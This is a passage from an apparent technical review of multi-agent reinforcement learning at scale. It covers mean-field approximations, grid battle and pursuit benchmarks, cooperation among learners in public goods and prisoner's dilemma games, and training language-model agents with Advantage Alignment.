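The mean-field approximation replaces the other agents with a summary of how they are distributed over states and actions. In *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the summary is the average action of an agent's neighbours, $\bar a_j$. If the actions are categories, this average gives the share of neighbours taking each one.

Agent $j$ learns a value for each combination of state, own action and average neighbour action. After receiving reward $r_j$ and reaching state $s'$, it updates this value:

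$$Q_j(s, a_j, \bar a_j) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_j(s, a_j, \bar a_j) + \alpha\,\big[r_j + \gamma\, v_j(s')\big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves, and $v_j(s')$ is the average value of the agent's likely actions in the next state. With 20 neighbours and five actions, a table of joint actions would need about 477 trillion entries per state. The mean-field version needs 53,130, because it records only how many neighbours take each action.

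The paper tests the method on the Ising model of magnetism, for which the correct answer is known. Each agent on a grid chooses up (+1) or down (−1) and earns more when it matches its neighbours. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which applies mean-field methods to recorded data, uses the same test. With four neighbours, an interaction strength of 1 and no outside influence, the reward is

$$r_j = 2\,a_j\,\bar a_j$$

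Suppose three neighbours choose up and one chooses down, so $\bar a_j = 0.5$. Choosing up earns 1 point and choosing down loses 1. The game has no later states, so each update moves the estimate towards the latest reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for up rises from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.19 and 0.271, and approaches 1.

The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ sets how random its choices are. The table shows its behaviour at $\tau = 1$ after it has learned the values.

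| Neighbours choosing up | Average action | Value of up | Value of down | Chance that the agent chooses up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **25%** | −0.5 | −1 | 1 | 12% |
| **50%** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| **75%** | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 88% |
| **100%** | 1 | 2 | −2 | 98% |

If every agent responded to the population average, a group with 75% choosing up would move to 88%, then 95%, and settle at about 98%.

### When the approximation can be trusted

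In the Ising model, the average of an agent's own neighbours gives its exact reward, but the population average can be misleading. At a temperature of 1.5, using the population average gives a prediction of a stable 89% majority, but according to physicist Lars Onsager's 1944 exact solution, no lasting majority forms on a very large grid above a temperature of about 1.13 with these rewards. Adding agents doesn't remove the error, because each agent still has only four neighbours, who may differ from the population as a whole.

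When each agent does interact with the whole population, the error shrinks as the group grows. If 100 agents each choose up with probability one half, the share choosing up typically varies by 5 percentage points. With 10,000 agents, it varies by 0.5. *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* (2024) bounds the part of the error that comes from agents' random choices of action. For $N$ agents with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, this part is at most

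$$\frac{|S|\sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With ten states and four actions, the bound is 0.2 for 10,000 agents. For 100 agents it is 2, the largest possible difference between two distributions on this measure, so it guarantees nothing. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound. Halving the bound takes four times as many agents.

Small differences can also grow during a game. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (2024) gives an error bound that can rise exponentially with the number of steps, so a long game may need an unrealistic number of agents to keep the bound small. For example, if the error starts at $1/\sqrt N$ with $N$ agents and grows by 10% per step, keeping it below 0.1 takes about 670 agents in a ten-step game but 19 billion in a 100-step game. The game's length is less of a problem if differences shrink as it is played.

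The agents must also be interchangeable. An average can't show whether a car or a lorry took a road, which matters if lorries cause more congestion. *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (2025) relaxes this condition by sorting players into several populations and summarizing each separately. The error then depends on the size of each population and how strongly it affects the game. Splitting 1,000 agents into ten equal types makes the random variation in each type's average about three times as large as in the average of the whole group.

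Mean-field games also assume that one agent can't noticeably change the population. In the public goods game, an agent that gives 1 unit then appears to lose all of it, because the approximation ignores the gift's effect on the pot. If $r/N$ stays at 0.5, the agent actually loses only 0.5. Under the approximation, the other agents also can't detect a single defector, so they can't punish it.

"Mean-field" can refer to two goals. In a mean-field game, the goal is a policy that no agent would benefit from abandoning on its own, while in mean-field control it is the policy with the highest average return when every agent uses it. In the one-shot public goods game, agents give nothing under the first goal and everything under the second.

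### Learning a short description of the population

Even a summary of the population can be too large to learn from. With 25 states and 16 actions, recording the share of agents in each combination takes 400 numbers. Makkar, Unger and colleagues trained a network to find a shorter description from recorded data (*Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*, 2026).

They tested it on a one-step routing game. Each agent travels from one of five origins to one of five destinations, choosing one of four nodes in each of two middle layers. The network of routes has 56 links, and each route uses three of them. Let $u$ be the share of the population on a link, divided by the link's capacity. The travel time on that link is then

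$$t(u) = t_0 + a\,u + b\,u^2$$

Here $t_0$ is the travel time on an empty link, and $a$ and $b$ set how fast congestion builds up. Each link has its own values for all three. An agent's reward falls as its total travel time rises, so the loads on the 56 links are all the information it needs about the other agents.

The network converts each sampled agent's route into a list of numbers and averages the lists. A simpler method first averages the origins, destinations and middle nodes separately, which loses information about how they combine. For example, if one agent goes from origin 1 to node 1 and another goes from origin 2 to node 2, swapping their nodes changes the links they use but not the separate averages.

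Makkar and colleagues used up to 200,000 recorded choices, each with a sample of up to 1,024 agents from the population. With the most data, the learned description predicted rewards better than the simpler averages did, and better than using no population information. On average, it also did better than a network given all 400 shares, although a larger network or longer training might change that. A network given the true link loads was more accurate than the learned description.

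The paper's theoretical error bound shrinks with the square root of both the number of recordings and the number of agents sampled for each. More recordings can't make up for sampling too few agents. The full algorithm required too much computation to run, so the researchers tested only the part that learns the description, and the resulting policies. In games with more steps, a description of the current population may not be enough, because two populations that look the same now can behave differently later.

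The experiment measured how close the agents' policies were to equilibrium, not how well the population did. When agents are self-interested, as they are in this game, the population can do worse in equilibrium than it otherwise could. For example, suppose one road always takes an hour and another takes $z$ hours when a share $z$ of drivers use it. In equilibrium, everyone takes the second road and the trip takes an hour. If half the drivers took each road, the average trip would take 45 minutes.

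### Battles and pursuits with 100 agents

*SCoUT* tested its method in two grid games, training it for 4 million steps at each group size on a machine with one L40 GPU. In Battle, two teams try to eliminate each other within 200 steps. Only one team learned, while the other used a fixed policy from earlier training, so only 100 of the 200 agents in the largest test were learning. The strongest baseline was ExpoComm, which passes messages along a preset pattern of connections.

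| Battle | 20 v 20 | 64 v 64 | 81 v 81 | 100 v 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***SCoUT*, games won** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **ExpoComm, games won** | 0% | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| ***SCoUT*, opponents eliminated** | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| **ExpoComm, opponents eliminated** | 11% | 94% | 72% | 75% |

ExpoComm failed in the smallest battle but won nearly all the larger ones. From 64 agents upwards, it kept winning but eliminated fewer opponents. Independent Q-learners won no games at any size. CommFormer, which uses attention to decide whose messages matter, also won none, but its two largest runs stopped early. After six days, about four times as long as *SCoUT* took, it had completed only 35% of its training for the largest battle.

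In Pursuit, agents try to surround evaders that move at random. Catching an evader in the open takes four agents, and an episode lasts up to 500 steps. The map grew more slowly than the number of agents.

| Pursuit | 20 pursuers, 8 evaders | 40, 16 | 60, 24 | 80, 32 | 100, 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pursuers per 1,000 squares** | 12.5 | 19.8 | 24.0 | 26.4 | 27.8 |
| ***SCoUT*, evaders caught** | 94% | 93% | 89% | 90% | 88% |
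| ***SCoUT*, episodes with all caught** | 70% | 50% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| **ExpoComm, evaders caught** | 86% | 58% | 62% | 72% | 69% |
| ***SCoUT* without groups, evaders caught** | 57% | 10% | 14% | 37% | 41% |

The share of evaders caught fell only slightly, and it is a better measure than the rate of complete captures, which falls as evaders are added even if each one is just as likely to be caught. For example, a team that catches each evader with a probability of 94%, independently of the rest, catches all of them in 61% of episodes with eight evaders but in only 8% of episodes with 40.

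However, the density of pursuers more than doubled, which probably made it easier to surround an evader. This may explain why the version without groups improved between 40 and 100 pursuers. Removing the groups also removed the group critic, so the comparison doesn't show whether the groups or the critic mattered more.

### Navigation with up to 128 agents

Pezzetti and colleagues studied tasks in which agents have to reach a set of targets and don't affect each other's movement. Their method, SALT, learns how to reach a target separately from deciding which agent goes where:

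1. Train a single policy to reach any target, and estimate the cost of getting there from each position.
2. Calculate the cost of every pairing of agent and target.
3. Assign each agent a different target so that the total cost is as low as possible.
4. Let each agent take a step towards its target, then repeat the assignment if needed.

Suppose agent A is 2 steps from target 1 and 5 steps from target 2, while agent B is 3 steps from target 1 and 9 steps from target 2. If A takes its nearest target, B must take target 2, and the total is 11 steps. Sending A to target 2 and B to target 1 reduces the total to 8. For $N$ agents, a standard algorithm finds the best assignment in time proportional to $N^3$.

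Pezzetti and colleagues proved that the expected cost of this approach is no higher than the cost of the best assignment, as calculated from ideal single-agent policies. The approach is optimal if movement involves no randomness, but otherwise a joint policy could do better by planning for later changes in the assignment.

In a grid world with 2 to 128 agents, the map grew with the number of agents to keep the density of targets roughly constant. SALT learned to bring 99% of agents to their targets at every group size. With eight agents, MAPPO didn't reach 70% in 2 billion interactions. Where both reached the same level, SALT needed up to 480 times fewer interactions.

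The comparison shows how much it helps to know a task's structure in advance. SALT calculates the assignment centrally, while MAPPO has to discover it by trial and error. Eight agents can divide up eight targets in 40,320 ways. In Battle, by contrast, agents can do well by fighting whoever is nearby. This fits Geng and colleagues' point that difficulty depends on how much agents rely on each other, not just on their number.

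The method also worked on a simulated road network of southern Manhattan with 2,087 intersections. After training with 20 vehicles, SALT handled fleets of 1 to 100 without retraining. Compared with a standard shortest-path method, it reduced median travel time by 15% for one vehicle and 21% for 100. A single vehicle has no others to coordinate with, so much of the improvement probably came from better routing. The vehicles also didn't slow each other down.

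### Swarms and persistent worlds

The language-model "swarms" of Jha and colleagues had at most 16 agents. In the maze task described earlier, the researchers also compared communicating teams with the same number of agents trained alone. Six communicating agents beat six trained alone by about 7 percentage points. Four communicating agents also did better than four trained alone, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the largest groups, agents trained alone nearly always found the exit, so communication could improve the results only slightly.

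In 2019, Joseph Suarez and colleagues introduced Neural MMO, a persistent world in which agents search for food and water and can attack each other. They trained populations of up to 128 agents. Agents trained in larger populations outcompeted those trained in smaller ones, and groups with separate networks spread into different niches to avoid competition. These agents do have conflicting interests, but outliving others measures competitive skill rather than cooperation.

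In Pursuit, navigation and the maze, by contrast, the learning agents have no conflict of interest, and in Battle the conflict is only between teams. These results show that training can work with about 100 agents, but they provide little evidence about cooperation between self-interested agents.

### Telling coordination from separate efforts

A large group may consist of many small groups that hardly affect each other. If 100 agents fight in 25 separate places, a method only has to handle four at a time. Enlarging the map along with the group makes this more likely. In Battle, the density stayed at 80 agents per 1,000 squares from 64 agents a side upwards, and each agent could see only three squares away. A skill that worked in one part of the map could therefore work in a larger battle without wider coordination.

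Keeping the map the same size as agents are added tests how they cope with crowding, but it can also make the task easier, as the rising density in Pursuit probably did. Running the test with a fixed map and again with a fixed density helps separate the effect of group size from that of density. An experimenter can also divide a map of 100 agents into four closed areas with 25 agents each. If each agent does as well as it did on the open map, testing 100 agents shows little more than testing 25 would have.

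Jha and colleagues compared a team with the same number of separately trained agents, which shows whether working together adds anything. Another useful control is training without messages, which lowered the success rate of four-agent teams in the maze by 19 percentage points. Agents that couldn't communicate tended to try the same door first, so they did worse when the exit was behind another one. Communicating agents split up and did about equally well wherever the exit was.

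The same checks apply to social dilemmas. If 105 agents are split among 15 separate orchards, they may just be playing 15 seven-agent games of Commons Harvest. Each agent's choices then affect only six others, and a defector can ruin only its own orchard. A test of cooperation among all 105 agents would need a resource that they all depend on and that any of them can use up.

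## Studying cooperation in large populations that play simple games

Another way to scale to large populations is to keep the game simple. For decades, researchers in evolutionary game theory have placed thousands of agents on a grid or network and let each play a payoff-table game with its neighbours. These simulations keep every agent, unlike mean-field methods, which replace the other agents with an average. This is feasible because each agent can be represented by only a few numbers.

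In most of this work, the agents learn by imitation. An agent is more likely to copy a neighbour that earned more than it did. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards agents that learn from their own rewards. One reason is that imitators have to know what others earn, whereas people usually see only what others do.

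### A standard experiment on a grid

*Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) placed 10,000 agents on a 100 by 100 grid whose opposite edges join, so every agent has four neighbours.

1. Each agent starts with a random action and a table of six Q-values. The table has one value for giving and one for keeping in each of three situations: most neighbours gave in the last round, most kept, or two did each.
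2. In every round, the agent takes the action with the higher value in its current situation. It picks at random 1% of the time.
3. Each agent starts a public goods game with its four neighbours. The pot is multiplied by $r$ and split among the five players.
4. The agent looks at its neighbours' new actions and updates the value of the action it took.

If the agent took action $a$ in situation $s$, earned $\pi$ and is now in situation $s'$, the update is

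$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow 0.9\,Q(s,a) + 0.1\left[\pi + 0.9 \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Suppose $r = 4$ and one neighbour gives. An agent that also gives earns 4 × 2/5 − 1 = 0.6, while one that keeps its unit earns 0.8. If the value of giving was 2 and the best value in the new situation is also 2, the value of giving becomes 1.8 + 0.1 × (0.6 + 1.8) = 2.04. Each agent also takes part in its neighbours' games, but it learns only from the game it starts.

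Some agents kept giving once $r$ exceeded about 3.29, but among imitators this happened only above 4.59. Cooperation first appears at these thresholds, but most agents don't yet cooperate there. At $r = 4.60$, only about 13% of the imitators gave.

Cooperating imitators survived in clusters, where they mostly met each other, while cooperating Q-learners were scattered across the grid. According to Zheng and colleagues, this is because an agent whose neighbours mostly defect earns more at once by keeping, but helps bring about a neighbourhood in which nobody gives and everyone earns nothing. Agents that remember such outcomes and value later rewards therefore give from time to time. Cooperation did not appear when agents forgot old experience quickly or put little weight on future rewards.

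Letting agents opt out for a fixed payoff of 1 lowered the threshold to $r = 2.02$. The threshold can't go below 2, because a giver earns at most $r - 1$, which exceeds the opt-out payoff only when $r$ is above 2. But between $r = 2.13$ and $r = 2.50$, raising $r$ reduced cooperation.

### Policy gradients and a reward for local cooperation

In *MAPPO-LCR*, Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained 40,000 agents on a 200 by 200 grid with MAPPO. All agents shared one policy network, and a central critic took the whole grid as input. Each agent played in five overlapping groups, one centred on itself and one on each of its four neighbours, and its reward was the total from all five. An agent that gives loses 5 points and gets back $r/5$ from each group, so giving changes its reward by $r - 5$, whatever the others do.

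In 50 runs at each value of $r$, agents trained with MAPPO all ended up defecting when $r$ was below 5 and cooperating when it was above 5. At exactly 5, an average of 42.5% cooperated. MAPPO thus produced cooperation only where there was no longer a dilemma. Independent learners using PPO had the same threshold, but their results varied more between runs.

The researchers then added a reward for local cooperation, $3N_i/4$, where $N_i$ counts the cooperators among agent $i$ and its four neighbours. An agent's own cooperation raises this bonus by 0.75, so a selfish agent benefits from cooperating once $r$ exceeds 4.25. In the experiment, all agents cooperated from $r = 4.4$ upwards and none did at 4.3, where the gain from cooperating was only 0.05 points. The bonus therefore works like the reward changes described earlier, by making cooperation benefit the individual. It also let agents recover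 from universal defection, which imitators can't do because they have no cooperators to copy.

The table compares four learning rules in this game.

| Learning rule | Where cooperation begins | Cooperators at r = 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Imitation** | r = 3.7 | 76% |
| **Q-learning** | Low values of r | Slightly under half |
| **MAPPO** | r = 5.0 | 0% |
| **MAPPO with local reward** | r = 4.4 | 100% |

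The Q-learners' cooperation may partly reflect poor learning. At $r = 6$, giving earns an extra point whatever the others do, yet fewer than 60% of the Q-learners gave. If the same agents fail to give when giving is plainly better, their cooperation at a low $r$ is weak evidence of reciprocity.

Imitators needed a much higher $r$ in Zheng and colleagues' experiment than in Yang and colleagues'. One possible reason is that Yang and colleagues started with cooperators filling half the grid, which gave imitators a ready-made cluster, while Zheng and colleagues started with a random mixture. How each experiment counts payoffs from overlapping games may also matter. A threshold for $r$ from one set-up therefore can't be applied to another, even when both use a public goods game on a grid.

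### The shape of the network

Son, Hailes and Musolesi (August 2026) tested how the pattern of connections between agents affects agents learning to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*. The population had only 32 agents, each with its own deep Q-network. In each interaction, an agent met a random neighbour and saw only that neighbour's last action. They generated 100 connection networks of each of three types and ran each one for 100,000 rounds.

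Denser networks produced more defection. When any two agents had more than a 20% chance of being linked, which gives each agent at least six neighbours on average, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. Cooperation was higher in networks with a longer average path, meaning more steps between two typical agents.

In two of the network types, path length and the number of neighbours change together, so their effects can't be separated. The third type, the Watts-Strogatz network, starts as a ring in which every agent has four neighbours, and some links are then moved to random places. This shortens paths while keeping the average number of neighbours at four. Mutual defection stayed below 60% of interactions when the average path was longer than 3.5 steps, but reached over 90% in some networks where it was shorter than 3.

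Son and colleagues suggest that defection spreads faster when paths are short. But moving links also breaks up local groups in which an agent's neighbours are linked to each other, and this could be the cause instead. In their 2026 review, Zheng and colleagues describe a study in which a grid helped learners cooperate only if they played and learned within overlapping neighbourhoods.

The proposed explanation for the effect of neighbours is that an agent with many neighbours is less likely to meet the same strategy twice in a row, so a partner's later response to its action matters less. This resembles lowering the discount factor. With the payoffs in this experiment and a discount factor of 0.99, always cooperating with a tit-for-tat player is worth 20 and always defecting is worth −19.5. At a discount factor of 0.2, both are worth 0.25.

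Empty squares on a grid also reduce the number of neighbours. *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that Q-learners that stayed in place cooperated more as the grid became emptier. Raising the temptation to defect didn't eliminate cooperation, although it often does among agents that imitate others.

### Reputation and identity

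Son and colleagues also let each of the 32 agents choose its partner from the other 31. Agents saw each candidate's last one, five or ten actions, a simple form of reputation. In half the settings, they also saw a number identifying the candidate. Each setting had 20 runs of 200,000 rounds.

Without identities, the final level of mutual cooperation did not differ significantly between the three history lengths. Cooperation spread within about 50,000 rounds with a single past action, but rose more slowly with a longer history and peaked at around 100,000 rounds. The researchers attribute the delay to defectors, who could use the longer record to find unconditional cooperators and avoid agents that retaliate.

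Showing agents their partners' identities reduced cooperation when agents saw only one past action. Both agents then cooperated in under 30% of interactions, compared with over 50% when agents saw identities and at least five past actions. An agent that sees only its partner's last action has two situations to learn, or 62 if it can also identify each of 31 partners. Defectors have less to learn than popular cooperators, because a defector needs to learn about only the victim it selects, while a popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate against everyone who exploits it. Agents in a larger population would have more identities to learn.

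Zheng and colleagues' review reports that reputation has promoted cooperation in other studies of Q-learners, but it gives no effect sizes. The partner-selection experiment suggests that the benefit depends on what information the record contains, since information that helps cooperators find each other can also help defectors find cooperators.

### Selfish learners that keep changing partners

Changing partners can also help selfish learners cooperate, even without reputation. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin, 2021) simulated 1,000 agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. Each agent's strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, as in the LOLA experiment at the start of this reference. After each game, which lasted about 10,000 rounds on average, agents adjusted their strategies slightly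 in the direction that would have raised their own payoff.

When agents kept the same partner, the average payoff ended slightly above 1, close to that of mutual defection. When they met a random partner at each step, the average payoff first fell and then rose to 3, the payoff of full cooperation. This happened across 100 runs. Random meetings also helped when agents tried small random changes instead of calculating the best direction to change.

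The agents could even learn to take turns exploiting each other in a version of the game where this pays more than mutual cooperation, and the population reached the best average payoff of 4. But meeting different partners within a small subgroup wasn't always enough, and McAvoy and colleagues found no simple rule for how large the subgroup has to be.

### How different learning rates help

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, October 2026) replaced the random meetings with rounds in which each of 2,500 agents played every other agent before all of them updated simultaneously. A strategy consisted only of $p$, the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and $q$, the probability after it defected. Cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by $c = 0.5$ and raised its partner's by $b = 1$.

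When every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, the whole population ended up always defecting. When the rates were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, the population moved towards generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and forgives some defections. The average payoff was then close to 0.5, the most the population could earn.

As in the simplified game used to explain LOLA, cooperating more benefits a player only if the partner responds strongly enough. Each extra cooperative act lowers the player's payoff by $c$, and the partner's response raises it by $b(p - q)$, so the partner's $p - q$ must exceed $c/b$, which is one half here.

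The population reaches cooperation in four stages:

1. Strategies start at random, so the average $p - q$ is zero and everyone learns to cooperate less. Fast learners soon defect almost always, while slow learners have barely changed.
2. The slow learners now face mostly defectors. How they respond to defection matters in almost every round, but how they respond to cooperation rarely does, so they lower $q$ and largely keep their $p$.
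3. Nobody forgives any longer, but slow learners that started with a high $p$ now play something like tit-for-tat. They make cooperation pay, and the others raise their own $p$.
4. Once most agents return cooperation, forgiving also pays. The agents raise $q$ until $p - q$ is about one half.

When all agents learn at the same rate, too few still have a high $p$ at the third stage. A further test, which changed the learning rates at that stage, supports this explanation. The mixed-rate population still cooperated when given equal, sufficiently low rates, and giving the equal-rate population mixed rates didn't make it cooperate.

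The strategy space is also small enough to prove that, if nobody forgives and $q$ stays fixed, the population reaches tit-for-tat whenever the average of $(bs - c)(1 + s)$ is positive, where $s$ is an agent's $p - q$. This expression is about 1 for a tit-for-tat player and about −0.5 for a constant defector, so in a mixture of the two, it is enough for slightly more than a third to play tit-for-tat. The condition is not necessary. In the simulation with mixed rates, agents were already moving towards tit-for-tat and becoming more forgiving before the population met this condition.

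The researchers repeated the experiment with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. Under the same settings, populations of 10 often had different outcomes, while populations of 1,000 almost always had the same one. More varied learning rates allowed cooperation at lower ratios of benefit to cost, but at some ratios no amount of variation helped. After random disturbances, populations with mixed rates returned to cooperation in all 500 simulations, while those with equal rates never did.

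Adding small random changes to the updates also led a population with equal learning rates to something like generous tit-for-tat, although an isolated pair with the same noise still defected. Random encounters may help partly by adding similar noise, because an agent that learns from one partner at a time gets a very uneven picture of the population. Neither paper tests this. The two experiments also use different strategies, so they don't show whether random encounters or mixed learning rates help more.

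### When agents learn where to go

Cooperation also depends on where agents are, and learners that can move may create patterns that nobody designed. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) placed 448 cooperators and 192 defectors on a ring of 64 patches. Cooperators produced a resource that everyone consumed, and crowding penalized all agents. Agents couldn't change type and learned only whether to stay, move left or move right. Their Q-tables covered 729 situations, based on their own patch and the two beside it.

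Cooperators learned to move towards richer patches and gathered there. The table shows how this affected the group's total payoff, averaged over ten training runs. In the last column, agents were penalised during training for crowding others, but the payoff shown excludes this penalty. A clustering score of 1 means that cooperators are as clustered as they would be by chance.

| Who learns | Clustering of cooperators | Group payoff | Group payoff with toll |
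|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody (random movement)** | 0.9 | 2,199 | — |
| **Cooperators only** | 24.7 | 1,759 | 2,038 |
| **Both, at the same rate** | 7.9 | 1,977 | 2,203 |
| **Both, cooperators four times as fast** | 14.7 | 1,783 | 2,176 |

In every tested setting where cooperators learned without the toll, the group did worse than with random movement. Gathering hardly changed the total amount of resource consumed, because each cooperator produced the same amount anywhere, but it greatly increased crowding. An agent entering a patch considered its own discomfort but not the discomfort it caused others. The toll corrected this and recovered the whole loss when both types learned at the same rate.

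When cooperators learned four times as fast as defectors, the clusters travelled around the ring. Left and right are equivalent in the rules, but most agents in a travelling cluster had learned to prefer the same direction. When Zhang and Zhao removed only this preference from the policies, the number of runs with travelling clusters fell from 49 out of 50 to none in one setting. Travelling clusters also appeared, disappeared or changed direction as training continued, so a pattern seen at one point in training may not last.

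### Which findings carry over to richer games

These populations are large, but each game has few players, as with the separate orchards described earlier. Each public goods game on the grid has five players, so a larger grid gives steadier averages and more room for clusters but doesn't weaken an individual's incentive to give. In the experiments with random encounters and mixed learning rates, an agent can meet anyone in the population, but always in a two-player game. It can therefore retaliate against a defector without hurting bystanders, which is much harder in Commons Harvest.

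The agents also have few choices and little memory, so researchers can inspect every value an agent has learned and sometimes prove where a population will end up. But cooperating in these games takes a single action, whereas an agent in Clean Up has to find the river, clean it and return to the orchard. McAvoy et al. and Wolfe and Plotkin also mostly let agents calculate exactly how a change in strategy would affect their payoff. In a richer game, agents have to estimate this from noisy experience.

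None of these experiments used a game like Clean Up or Commons Harvest, and Son and colleagues leave sequential social dilemmas to future work. Some findings have parallels in richer games. Rewarding agents for others' success raised cooperation in SocialJax, much as the local reward did on the grid. In Willis and colleagues' Commons Harvest, the seven agents got in each other's way, a problem similar to that of the crowded agents on the ring. The results on network shape, partner identity and mixed learning rates have no parallel in the richer games discussed so far.

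Mixed learning rates would be easy to test by training seven independent learners in Commons Harvest, once with equal rates and once with different rates that have the same average. Each agent would need its own network, because agents that share a network also share its learning rate. The effect may well be weaker than in the simple game, since Wolfe and Plotkin point out that slow learners can only preserve reciprocity that already exists. Among 2,500 random strategies in the simple game, about 25 start with $p$ above 0.9 and $q$ below 0.1, which is close to tit-for-tat. A neural network with random weights is very unlikely to start by harvesting with restraint and punishing agents that don't, so slow learners in Commons Harvest might have nothing useful to preserve.

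## Training and testing groups of language-model agents

A language model starts with what it has learned from human writing about trust, fairness and revenge, rather than with random weights, so it may cooperate or retaliate before any training in a game. It also acts by writing text, which lets it negotiate, make promises and lie. But each action takes far more computation than a move by a small network, which limits how many agents researchers can train and for how long.

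### What changes with language models

Text makes the set of possible actions enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are $10^{100}$ possible messages of 20 tokens. LOQA can't work with this many actions because it sums over all of them, and LOLA is impractical for networks with billions of parameters. Experimenters can shrink the set by allowing only one token per action, but then the agents can't negotiate.

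If a model writes 100 tokens before each action, at 50 tokens per second, a single copy would need about 63 years to take a billion actions, the number each Melting Pot agent took in training. Running many copies in parallel would take less time but the same total computation. Experiments with language models therefore tend to use short games and few training runs.

Prior knowledge also makes the results harder to interpret. A model that recognises the prisoner's dilemma may repeat material about the game from its training data instead of working out what to do. Researchers can rename the actions, but a model may still recognise the game from its payoffs.

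### Groups that run together and groups that train together

In a prompted group, each agent is a copy of a finished model with its own instructions and record of the task. It can adapt to what it reads, but its weights stay the same. In a group trained together, the rewards from joint play change the weights. Some systems combine the two. In Kimi K2.5, for example, training changed only the agent that hands out the work, while its helpers' weights stayed fixed.

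*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) summarises what several developers report about their own large teams of agents. OpenAI says about 10,000 agents ran at once in the group that produced its Navier–Stokes proof. The agents could message others in their group, but researchers chose the version of the problem for each group, moved agents between problems and passed insights between groups. OpenAI did not try the problem with a single agent, so the result doesn't show how much the size of the group mattered.

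The other teams are smaller. Kimi's developers report up to 100 helper agents for K2.5 and 300 for K2.6. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 in teams of one to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks and found that scores rose with team size, but with diminishing gains. In a team of 100 that had only messaging tools and had to write machine-checked proofs, about a dozen agents came to lead the others. The agents' weights were fixed during the task, so this hierarchy came from their prompts and messages.

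All these figures are self-reported and count agents that ran at the same time. Experiments that train a whole group together are much smaller, with up to nine agents in Avalon-M1 and four in the work by Jha and colleagues described earlier. The large teams also work towards a shared goal, so they don't test cooperation between agents with conflicting interests.

### Ordinary reinforcement learning makes models greedy

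Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's knowledge of human cooperation survives training. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, they trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three two-player games of ten rounds each.

- The first was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. The prompt called the actions A and B and never named the game.
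- In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both players know all the values.
- In Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. Coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. Each player sends one message before both ask for a number of coins.

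In the last two games, if the players ask for more than there is, each gets a share in proportion to its request. When both ask for all ten coins in Trust-and-Split, each gets five, worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If the player with the losing hand asks for none, the other gets 100 points, and the average is 50. The losing player gives up only 5 points and gains 50 if its partner does the same for it in a later round. But it has to trust what its partner says about the partner's own hand, because neither player sees the other's hand until the round is over.

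All the models became greedy in all three games when trained as independent learners with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, their payoffs started above the payoff for mutual defection and then drifted down to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before becoming greedy, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told each other the truth about their hands but then asked for all the coins.

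### Advantage Alignment for language models

Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen 2.5 7B with Advantage Alignment, the shaping method that rewards helping a partner when the interaction has gone well. They made three changes to adapt the method to language models.

The first concerns how to estimate an action's advantage. Small agents usually learn a separate network that predicts future reward, but such networks are often unreliable for language models. The researchers instead ran several complete games from the same random seed, so every game had the same hands or item values. An agent's advantage in a given round is its reward from that round onwards, minus the average for the same agent and round in the other games. If an agent earns 60 points from round four onwards, and earned 30, 40 and 50 in three other games, its advantage in round four is 20.

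Second, every token an agent writes in a round gets the same credit. Third, the agent's partner is its current self in half the games and an earlier version in the other half. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, so storing many earlier versions took little memory.

The table shows the average reward per round in Trust-and-Split over eight training runs. Greedy agents learned from their own reward, and group-reward agents learned from the sum of both players' rewards.

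| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Greedy** | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| **Group-reward** | Group-reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| **Group-reward** | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | Group-reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

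Group-reward agents did best with each other but lost heavily to greedy agents. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment lost little to greedy partners, and their partners did better by cooperating than by being greedy. Advantage Alignment agents also exploited group-reward agents somewhat, because group-reward agents never retaliated.

Two of the eight runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play. If the agents in those runs earned 27.5 points each, the agents in the other six averaged about 46, so the average of 41.6 in the table is not typical of either group. The agents in the failed runs gradually stopped following the required answer format, a sign that training had become unstable.

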